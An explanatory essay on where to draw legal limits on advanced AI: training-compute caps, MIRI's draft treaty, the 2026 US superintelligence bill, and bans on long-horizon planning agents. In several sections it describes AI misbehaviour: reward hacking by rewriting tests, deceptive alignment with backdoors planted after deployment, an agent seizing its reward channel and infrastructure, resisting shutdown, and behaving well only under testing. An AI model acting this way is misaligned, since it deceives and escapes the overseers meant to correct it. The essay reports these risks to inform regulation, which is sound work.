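# Where to draw the line for advanced AI: limits on large training runs, on black-box end-to-end optimisation, or on specific techniques

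## How training compute, model size and black-box optimisation are defined

A law or treaty that restricts advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to define what it forbids. People who want such a restriction, often because they fear that developers will lose control of a very capable system, have proposed several limits. Some would cap the amount of computation used to train a model. Others would limit the automatic tuning of a whole system towards a final score, with no steps inside it that a person designed and can read. A narrower proposal would ban particular techniques, such as reinforcement learning for long-term goals. Some people think that none of these would work as a ban, and that governments should at most use computation to decide which developers need closer attention. Several of the machine-learning terms used in this dispute sound alike but measure different things.

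### How a model learns to write software

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the automatic adjustment of these numbers.

The company starts with pretraining, the most general stage, on a very large collection of text that includes a great deal of program code. Software cuts the text into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. The model predicts each token, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue a half-written program. If the program is bad, the continuation may be bad too, because the model has learned only what code tends to look like.

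Post-training is everything after pre-training, and it shapes the model's behaviour and skills. One method is imitation learning, in which the company collects requests with good answers, perhaps from experienced engineers, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The examples can also come from other models. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model on the output of its other models, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*.

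Reinforcement learning (RL) requires a way to score a model's attempts, but no example answers. For example, a company might give the model a programming problem, collect several attempts, score each one with automatic checks, and adjust the parameters to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The overview *DeepSeek* (2025) describes this loop for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised examples. Unlike imitation, which trains a model to do what its demonstrators did, RL favours whatever scores well, which can include methods no engineer would have written down.

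Pretraining has usually taken most of the computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that the imitation stage of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. This is an educated guess, because developers publish little about how they divide compute between stages. For DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length before answering, the researchers put post-training at about 20% of the total, and say that a year earlier they would not have expected so large a share.

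### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The usual shortcut for estimating it goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. That makes 6N for each token, and over D training tokens:

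C ≈ 6 × N × D

N here means the parameters that are active for a given token. In most designs that is all of them, but in a "mixture-of-experts" model each token passes through only some parts of the network. DeepSeek-V3 is a model of this kind. DeepSeek (2024) gives it 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and a pretraining set of 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

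Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times the correct figure. The formula also leaves out some work, such as the extra operations that long texts require, but this is usually a small amount. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25. The simple estimate is about 6% lower.

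Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips achieved. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training, peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Willison, in *deepseek v3*, reports 2,788,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If 3.3 × 10^24 operations took that long, each chip averaged about a third of its 16-bit peak, which is within the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues call typical. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format that roughly doubles the peak, and the share of that higher peak is nearer a sixth. Across 23 models for which both estimates exist, the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4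 on average.

Policy writers also measure stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a given collection. DeepSeek's run took about 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Twice as many chips could have performed the same number of FLOP in roughly half the time. A developer with a limited number of chips can therefore still complete a large run by taking longer, unless a limit on FLOP rules it out.

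Which computation to count in the total is partly a matter of choice. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, accepts estimates within 30%. It counts the computation that produces private artificial training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Under their own rule, Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to produce artificial data that another developer could reuse.

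The choice matters more in RL because a model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, and 6 × N × D covers only the tokens used to update the parameters. The extreme case in the study is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation.

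### Why a small model can be a large training run

Model size is the number of parameters. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the formula implies a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less data. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 with two unnamed models from the Commission's guidelines.

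| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Commission's Model C | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

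A law against large models and a law against large training runs would cover different models. Llama has fewer parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took more than eleven times the compute to train. Model C is about a sixth the size of Model A but took nearly twice the compute. Developers have a commercial reason to train small models with this much compute. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter produces the most capable model for a given training budget, a rule of thumb that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. Model C was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. This is an inefficient use of training compute, but small models are cheaper to run. A company with many customers may therefore save more on inference compute, which is used each time someone uses the finished model, than it spent on the extra training.

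### Black boxes and end-to-end optimisation

A system is a "black box" when people can see what goes into it and what comes out but cannot follow the reasons in between. A model can be a black box even when its developer publishes every parameter, because several hundred billion numbers do not by themselves explain its outputs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the deep machinery of current models as "effectively opaque to human observers", though it acknowledges that researchers can sometimes find features inside a model that correspond to particular inputs or outputs.

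Training is "end-to-end" when an automatic procedure adjusts all the parts of a system together towards one final score, and nobody specifies what the parts in between should do. Black-box end-to-end optimisation means that the system is trained this way and is also a black box, but either property can occur without the other. A pricing formula with three coefficients, which a computer tunes to maximise monthly profit, is end-to-end but readable. A language model that has only imitated short, single programming steps is a black box, but it is not end-to-end in this sense because nobody has optimised it for whether a finished product succeeds.

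The company could also train the software model on a longer job, such as adding a payment system to an online shop. It could let the model work for hours using any method, check only whether payments go through at the end, and use RL to reinforce whatever the model did before a success. The model may write notes along the way, but this training doesn't reward them for being true or legible.

The company could instead build a language-model agent, a system that does a long task by calling a model repeatedly, with tools and written intermediate steps. One call drafts a plan, another turns one item of the plan into code, and a third reviews that code before it runs. An engineer can read what passes between the calls and stop the work at any point. According to the research organisation Ought (2022), the central difficulty is breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, so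 that people can demonstrate and judge each one.

Each model inside such an agent remains a black box, but people can read the messages that pass between the models. The company could later train the whole system end to end with RL, using payments as the only score, and the written steps might then look the same but mean something else. Ought expected most real systems to fall somewhere between the two approaches, so the line between them is a matter of degree. A language-model agent may or may not be a long-term planning agent, which is a system built to choose plans over long horizons in pursuit of a goal.

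### Rewards, and two ways they go wrong

An outcome-based reward depends on an action's results. For example, a model scores a point if its program passes the checks. A process-based reward depends on an overseer's judgement of the action itself, as when an engineer reads the proposed code before anyone runs it and rates how sensible it looks. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* use the distinction slightly more narrowly, to separate feedback on a final answer from feedback on the reasoning that led to it. The broader sense is more useful for agents that act in the world, because under a process-based reward a model gains nothing from a trick that works only after the code has run. RL can use either kind of reward, so a ban on outcome-based reward would still allow RL with process-based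 reward.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model that cannot fix a bug might rewrite the test so that it always passes. Scher and colleagues report that current models tend to do this despite their developers' efforts to stop it. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training because good behaviour serves a different goal it has learned. A deceptively aligned coding model would write clean code while bad code might lead its developers to retrain it, then plant a backdoor once it was working on real servers.

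An inspector can catch the reward hacking by reading the altered check. Deceptive alignment is harder to regulate because a deceptively aligned model would perform well in testing.

### Bans, triggers and four tests

A compute cap forbids training above a stated number of FLOP. A trigger threshold lets a developer exceed the stated number but imposes duties such as reporting and testing. Scher and colleagues propose a cap at 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act sets a trigger at 10^25 FLOP; a developer who reaches it must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and may argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more compute than the proposed cap would allow, but less than the European trigger. A trigger set at the wrong level mostly causes needless paperwork or misses a model that officials should have examined,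 while a cap set at the wrong level blocks useful work or permits what it was meant to prevent.

Rules can also apply to research done before any training run. Restricted research is research that an agreement forbids or places under monitoring, such as work on more efficient training methods.

A government can ask four questions about any of these limits. The first is whether the limit tracks danger. Erben and colleagues argue that training compute is the best available proxy for what a model can do, but note that the link has weakened as post-training has grown. Capability is also not the same as danger, and limits on specific techniques rest on the idea that danger depends on how a model learned as well as how much compute it used.

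The limits also differ in how compliance can be checked. Chips and electricity use provide physical evidence of computing, and a company that sells computing time can estimate how much a customer used without seeing the customer's code. Checking which reward a developer chose relies on examining the software and asking the people who worked on it.

How long a compute cap stays effective depends largely on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same ability with less training compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after two years, allow a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today.

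Blanket limits can also block AI systems that people want. A cap on training compute applies equally to a weather model and an autonomous hacking system if both take the same number of FLOP to train, and a ban on reinforcement learning would stop a company that only wants to use it to make working software.

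## The case for banning training runs above a size limit

Supporters of a compute cap accept that it would stop some harmless projects, because they think nobody can reliably tell these apart from dangerous ones in advance. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI escaping human control. Scher and three colleagues at MIRI released the proposal, a draft treaty, in November 2025, and it appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to do it safely.

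### Why the ban applies before training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. They propose limiting training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

A government could instead let developers train what they like, test each finished model and lock away the dangerous ones. This would be harder, because the government would have to control the computers that could run a dangerous model as well as those that could train another. Scher and colleagues expect controls on running models to be more invasive than controls on training. They worry especially about a model that can do AI research, because it could find training methods that need less computing power and so undermine the limits on hardware. The tests could also miss a deceptively aligned model.

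Training compute is a plausible proxy for an AI system's ability because, according to MIRI, recent advances have come mainly from larger training runs. Compute is also fairly easy to define and measure. Large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments have some chance of detecting such runs.

A cap on training FLOP doesn't require a prediction about any particular model, so it can work even if nobody can tell, from a FLOP count or anything else, which models will be dangerous. Developers have already trained models up to a certain size, and people have used them without humanity losing control. There is no such experience with larger models. Scher and colleagues reason in roughly this way when they use existing models to judge which amounts of computing appear safe, at least with the algorithms of mid-2025.

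This supports a cap near the size of the largest existing models. The argument for a lower cap is that the world can raise a limit that proves too low, having missed only some useful models, whereas a limit that is too high may let somebody build a system that nobody can stop. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and say that many experts put the risk at about that level.

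The 10% figure summarises opinions that vary a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million has much less reason to give up models that already exist.

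The halt could last for decades. Alignment research studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once this research has solved its problems reliably for years and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. MIRI replies that an early system may not be good enough at the work, while a more capable one may be too dangerous to build. Anyone more hopeful about this plan would want a shorter pause, or a cap high enough to permit an AI that can do the research.

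### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft contains three limits on training and one on hardware. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as best guesses that need further study.

Anyone could train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Above that, a developer would have to give an international technical body its code, access to its data and an estimate of the FLOP needed before starting. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

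Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross this threshold by accident. Models of that size have so far seemed innocuous. Scher and colleagues want officials to monitor runs above the threshold partly as an early warning. If a medium-sized run produces a surprisingly able model, training methods have probably improved and the limits may need to come down. The rule would cover some very small models. For example, anyone repeating the training run of the European Commission's Model C would need signatures from both governments.

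The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Some models near the frontier in August 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, were trained with only a little more than this. Scher and colleagues set the limit below these models because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they wanted a margin in case the algorithms improve.

After only about thirteen months of algorithmic progress at the historical rate MIRI uses, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the cap. The cap therefore depends heavily on the treaty's separate ban on research into better algorithms.

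Arms control offers precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits on warship displacement that required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show only that governments can adopt these limits, not that they would work for AI. Kilotons also measure the explosion itself, whereas FLOP measure the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

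A ban on new large models would not affect the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and nobody can take those back. The treaty would therefore ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and count any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. People could still use these models and make modest changes to them.

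DeepSeek-R1 illustrates how tight this limit is. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If post-training made up 20% of that, as Erben and colleagues estimate, then post-training alone took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times what the treaty would allow.

The limit also depends on how operations are counted. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation is only half an operation. The treaty uses either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so this claim would not lower the total. The definitions list reinforcement learning and self-play as training, but they don't specify whether the total includes the operations used to generate a model's attempts during training. For a system like AlphaGo Zero, those operations would make up almost the whole total if they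 were counted.

The hardware limit is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Anyone with a cluster of linked chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider impractical enough to deter a secret developer. They say the limit might have to be lowered, perhaps to eight chips, but smaller clusters are harder for governments to find.

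The chip limit protects the cap on training new models much better than it protects the cap on post-training existing ones. At that speed, sixteen H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so somebody could download a published model and break the post-training ban in that time without ever owning a cluster that the treaty requires them to declare. The treaty does have other defences, such as rewards and protection for whistleblowers.

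### Exceptions for particular uses

Scher and colleagues don't want to stop work on self-driving cars or medical technology. The technical body they propose could let specific activities like these exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or treat smaller runs as approved by default. Its director-general would judge which activities are safe, and the United States and China could each veto the decision.

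A version of the treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has the same FLOP limits but different procedures. An exception needs a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead if the international agency doesn't respond within 30 days, whereas under the November 2025 draft the developer has to keep waiting. The agency can extend the 30-day deadline as often as it likes.

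With exceptions, the cap blocks fewer useful models, but officials have to make a judgement that the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. They must decide, before training, whether a large medical model will pick up dangerous general abilities. This may be easy if the model learns only from X-ray images, but it is much harder if the developer wants it to talk to doctors and trains it on a large part of the internet.

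The director-general could also change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either country could block a lasting reduction, even if a new training method had made the old limit unsafe.

### Why the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand

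In 2023, before MIRI suggested a cap, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made a global compute cap the main provision of a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues group their plan with *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and a 2025 paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues on a global "pause button" for computing.

Aguirre would cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of a finished system at 10^20 FLOP/s, the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. The proposed US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would apply from 10^25 operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The last column of the table assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as MIRI's two-year figure does.

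| Proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | Consequence | Limit on hardware or speed | Time to reach the training limit on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban, with exceptions | Owners must declare clusters above 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 12 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 | Pause, then federal approval | None in the definition of an advanced system | 4 months |
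| Aguirre | 10^27 | Ban | No system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s | 32 years |

Part of the disagreement is about existing models. The American line would not cover DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI's cap would have ruled out, but it would cover Llama 3.1 405B. Aguirre's cap was higher than any publicly known training run when he proposed it in 2025, so it would have blocked only later models. Governments therefore have a reason to choose the lowest figure if they think today's models are already close to dangerous, or the highest if they want to keep those models.

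The choice of limit also depends on how long it has to last. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a cap of 10^24 FLOP will allow the abilities that take 10^27 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues want their limit to hold for decades and don't assume that a research ban would stop every improvement, so they start with a low limit.

MIRI's speed limit is a threshold for inspection, so a company could still run a far larger cluster in a declared facility. Aguirre's would also restrict finished systems. A cap on training alone does not stop a company from using far more computing power to run an existing model.

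### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The legislation would temporarily pause advanced AI based on training compute and permanently ban superintelligence based on what a system can do.

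The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations closes a possible loophole, because chips can do some AI arithmetic on whole numbers. The European Union uses the same threshold, but reaching it would have a far heavier consequence under the House bill.

The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the limit every year. To keep it at the same level of ability, given MIRI's figure for the rate of progress, the department would have to cut it to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two, which is close to MIRI's own cap.

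Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start at once and end when the department had a full staff and clear rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. This is stricter than MIRI's treaty, which allows post-training up to 10^23 FLOP. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but under the pause as Stan describes it, a university would have to wait to adapt the model to answer questions about tax law, however little computing that took.

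Tying the end of the pause to staffing is also risky for both sides. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts in the department empty. One who opposed the law could fill them quickly and issue weak rules.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, each advanced model would also need approval before deployment, and the department could order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet or disabled.

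Accounts of the bill define superintelligence differently. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a definition covering AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, uses a wider definition that also includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An AI that did most office work as well as a typical employee might be legal under the first definition but illegal under the second.

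Under either version, a developer still can't be sure before training how capable a model will be, which is the problem that led MIRI to count FLOP. In the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but by then the system might be able to resist. Prevention would therefore have to depend mostly on the compute pause and the approvals that follow it. MIRI's treaty links the two kinds of rule more directly, through a presumption that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

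Some of the bill's other provisions target particular abilities and uses. Casar told reporters that the bill addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. It would also ban using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams.

Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

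An American law would leave foreign developers free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The day before Sanders introduced it, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

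Sanders and Casar wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, has since called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda from "day 1". Tom's Guide describes the bill as still in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even a Democratic majority would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

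## The case for banning particular techniques

A compute cap treats two training runs of the same size alike, even if one produces a model that imitates text and the other produces an agent that pursues profit for months. Supporters of technique bans think the agent is much more dangerous. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, makes this case. Its five authors include Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The paper proposes that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

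### Why an agent might seize control of its reward

Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the argument in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and explained it on a 2024 podcast hosted by Jakub Kraus. Suppose a company uses RL to train an agent to run an online shop. Each month, software reads the profit from a database and sends the agent a reward. The agent can form theories about its surroundings at least as well as a person can. It could theorise that the reward depends on the shop's profit, or that it depends on the number in the database, whatever the shop earns. Both theories fit everything the agent has seen, because the number has always matched the profit.

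Cohen assumes that the agent won't rule out the database theory in advance, that it gathers information when this is worthwhile, and that experimenting takes fairly few resources. The agent then has a reason to change the number once to test the theory. If the reward goes up, falsifying the number works better than selling things. The company would stop this as soon as it noticed, so the agent does better still if nobody can stop it. Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to take over our infrastructure if it can. It could then set its reward to the maximum, but the chance of interruption would never reach zero, and the agent could always reduce it a little by using more energy. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

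The assumption about the database theory is the easiest to dispute. RL strengthens behaviour that scored well, so an agent that has always earned its reward by selling things might just have learned the habits of a good shopkeeper. Cohen concedes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. But he argues that an agent will do better in a complicated world if it considers different explanations of what produces reward and acts on what it learns. If he is right, companies that train for performance will tend to produce such agents. Nobody knows how capable an agent would have to be before it stopped relying on the shopkeeper's habits.

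The argument also depends on a long time horizon. Cohen has designed an agent that talks to one person in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens. The agent would gain nothing from changing the outside world, however well it understood that world. This design would not suit a business that wants an agent to deal with customers all day. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026) lists short horizons among several possible solutions, along with imitating humans and "pessimism", which means judging an action by its worst plausible outcome. Cohen says all of these appear to make a system less capable. A company that adopted them could lose business to one that didn't, so he thinks countries will have to coordinate.

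Agents that never receive a reward can have the same incentive. For example, a program that searches for plans to meet a fixed sales target is more likely to meet it if it stops people from changing the target or switching the program off. Cohen and colleagues therefore direct their ban at long-term planning agents in general. RL agents with long horizons are the main example in current research.

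Cohen and his colleagues think testing wouldn't solve the problem. An inspector could give the agent a real opportunity to escape human control, but the agent might succeed. A fake opportunity is safer, and Cohen expects it to work on agents that can't tell they are in a test. But an agent that can tell has reason to behave well until the company deploys it. Researchers could test weaker agents successfully for years and still learn nothing about how this one would behave.

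### How the law would pick out a banned agent

The definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Cohen accepts that some such agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he wants to ban the capable ones because nobody yet knows how to make them safe.

Regulators would decide which agents are capable enough by listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating what resources and training methods could produce them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the resulting test from the Science paper, which counts a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that it might have those abilities, so a regulator doesn't have to show that it does. Osogami observes that the Science paper gives no figure for "enough" and that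 training compute is the only specific measure it suggests.

Cohen's proposal therefore needs a FLOP threshold too, but only for planning agents. He told Kraus that FLOP were a crude measure, and suggested the threshold might be anywhere from 10^20-something to 10^30-something. That range includes every model discussed so far. He would let developers train models of any size that only imitate human behaviour. He also expects the rule to block some harmless agents, because he doubts anyone can draw a tight boundary yet.

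In 2024, Cohen called existing chatbots a hybrid. They were technically reinforcement learners, because companies finished training them with RL based on human ratings, but most of their ability came from imitating text. RL has since become a larger part of training, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. A ban on all RL would cover nearly every chatbot, and people were already objecting in 2023 that "no RL" was a bad place to draw the line. A ban on long-term planning agents would be narrower. R1 can be rewarded for a single answer to a maths problem, whereas an agent that spends weeks building a payment system, and is rewarded only if customers use it, looks much more like what Cohen describes. His definition doesn't specify how long a "long" time horizon is.

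Osogami objects that training compute misses much of what makes an agent capable, because an agent can also search through many possible plans while it is running. Inference compute would be a poor replacement, because agents can store results for later use, which makes it hard to decide where one run ends, and several copies can work on a problem in parallel. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If sequences of up to 99 actions had proved very low risk, the rule would allow 100. This would restrict how people use an agent, however its developer trained it. But Osogami also warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it had chosen, in which case a good record at 99 actions would be little evidence of how it would behave over the next 99.

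The researchers Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy propose measuring agency inside the model itself and setting "hard ceilings on agency levels" to prevent the worst risks (Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2025). This would require a scale for agency, which has several components. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and others, lists goal-directedness, intelligence and the means a system has to affect the world. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether a system that plans very well but has no internet access has more agency than a mediocre planner with access to a bank account.

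### The research that MIRI's treaty would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty also restricts techniques, but mainly to stop better methods from undermining its compute cap. Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically cheaper to develop;
- methods for spreading training across many sites, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the FLOP limits;
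- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international office would classify each project as "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research, and could not support it elsewhere by funding, teaching, hosting or publishing it. The office could revise the categories as the field changed.

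Article VIII doesn't single out RL or planning. A better way of choosing pretraining text could be illegal even if the resulting model only imitated. A developer could still use a familiar RL method in a run below the cap if the method was on the approved list.

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for making an exception. The first is ordinary algorithmic progress. At the historical rate MIRI uses, after about two and a half years a single H100 could do what takes sixteen today. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

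Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another discovery of that size would let a developer at the 10^24 FLOP limit match a model that takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP today, more than DeepSeek-R1 took. Scher and colleagues also worry that somebody will find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less computing power. The treaty could therefore restrict work outside machine learning, such as attempts to copy the wiring of the brain.

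Researchers could keep working on particular applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. This exception is harder to apply to methods than to products. A hospital team might find a way to train a better tumour detector on half as many scans, then notice that the same method works on general language models. Each country would have to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries like this.

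### Limits on publishing methods

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. A ban on publication alone would slow the spread of a training method to people nobody supervises, but the company that discovered the method could keep using it and would have fewer competitors.

American law provides some precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors from disclosing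 or even using their inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders for patents related to cryptography. Scientists have also occasionally restricted themselves. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons were in 1946, because companies and universities around the world already know how to train large models. A publication ban can only keep future discoveries secret.

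### AI that improves AI

Bans on using AI to develop AI mostly aim to limit how fast AI advances. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years, leaving people little time to notice that something has gone wrong. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that many developers recognise the danger in their own safety policies. Google DeepMind warns in its policy that people might misuse models that accelerate AI progress, and that other powerful models could then emerge or spread unsafely. British and American government agencies have also warned of AI agents that help to build AI specialised for causing harm.

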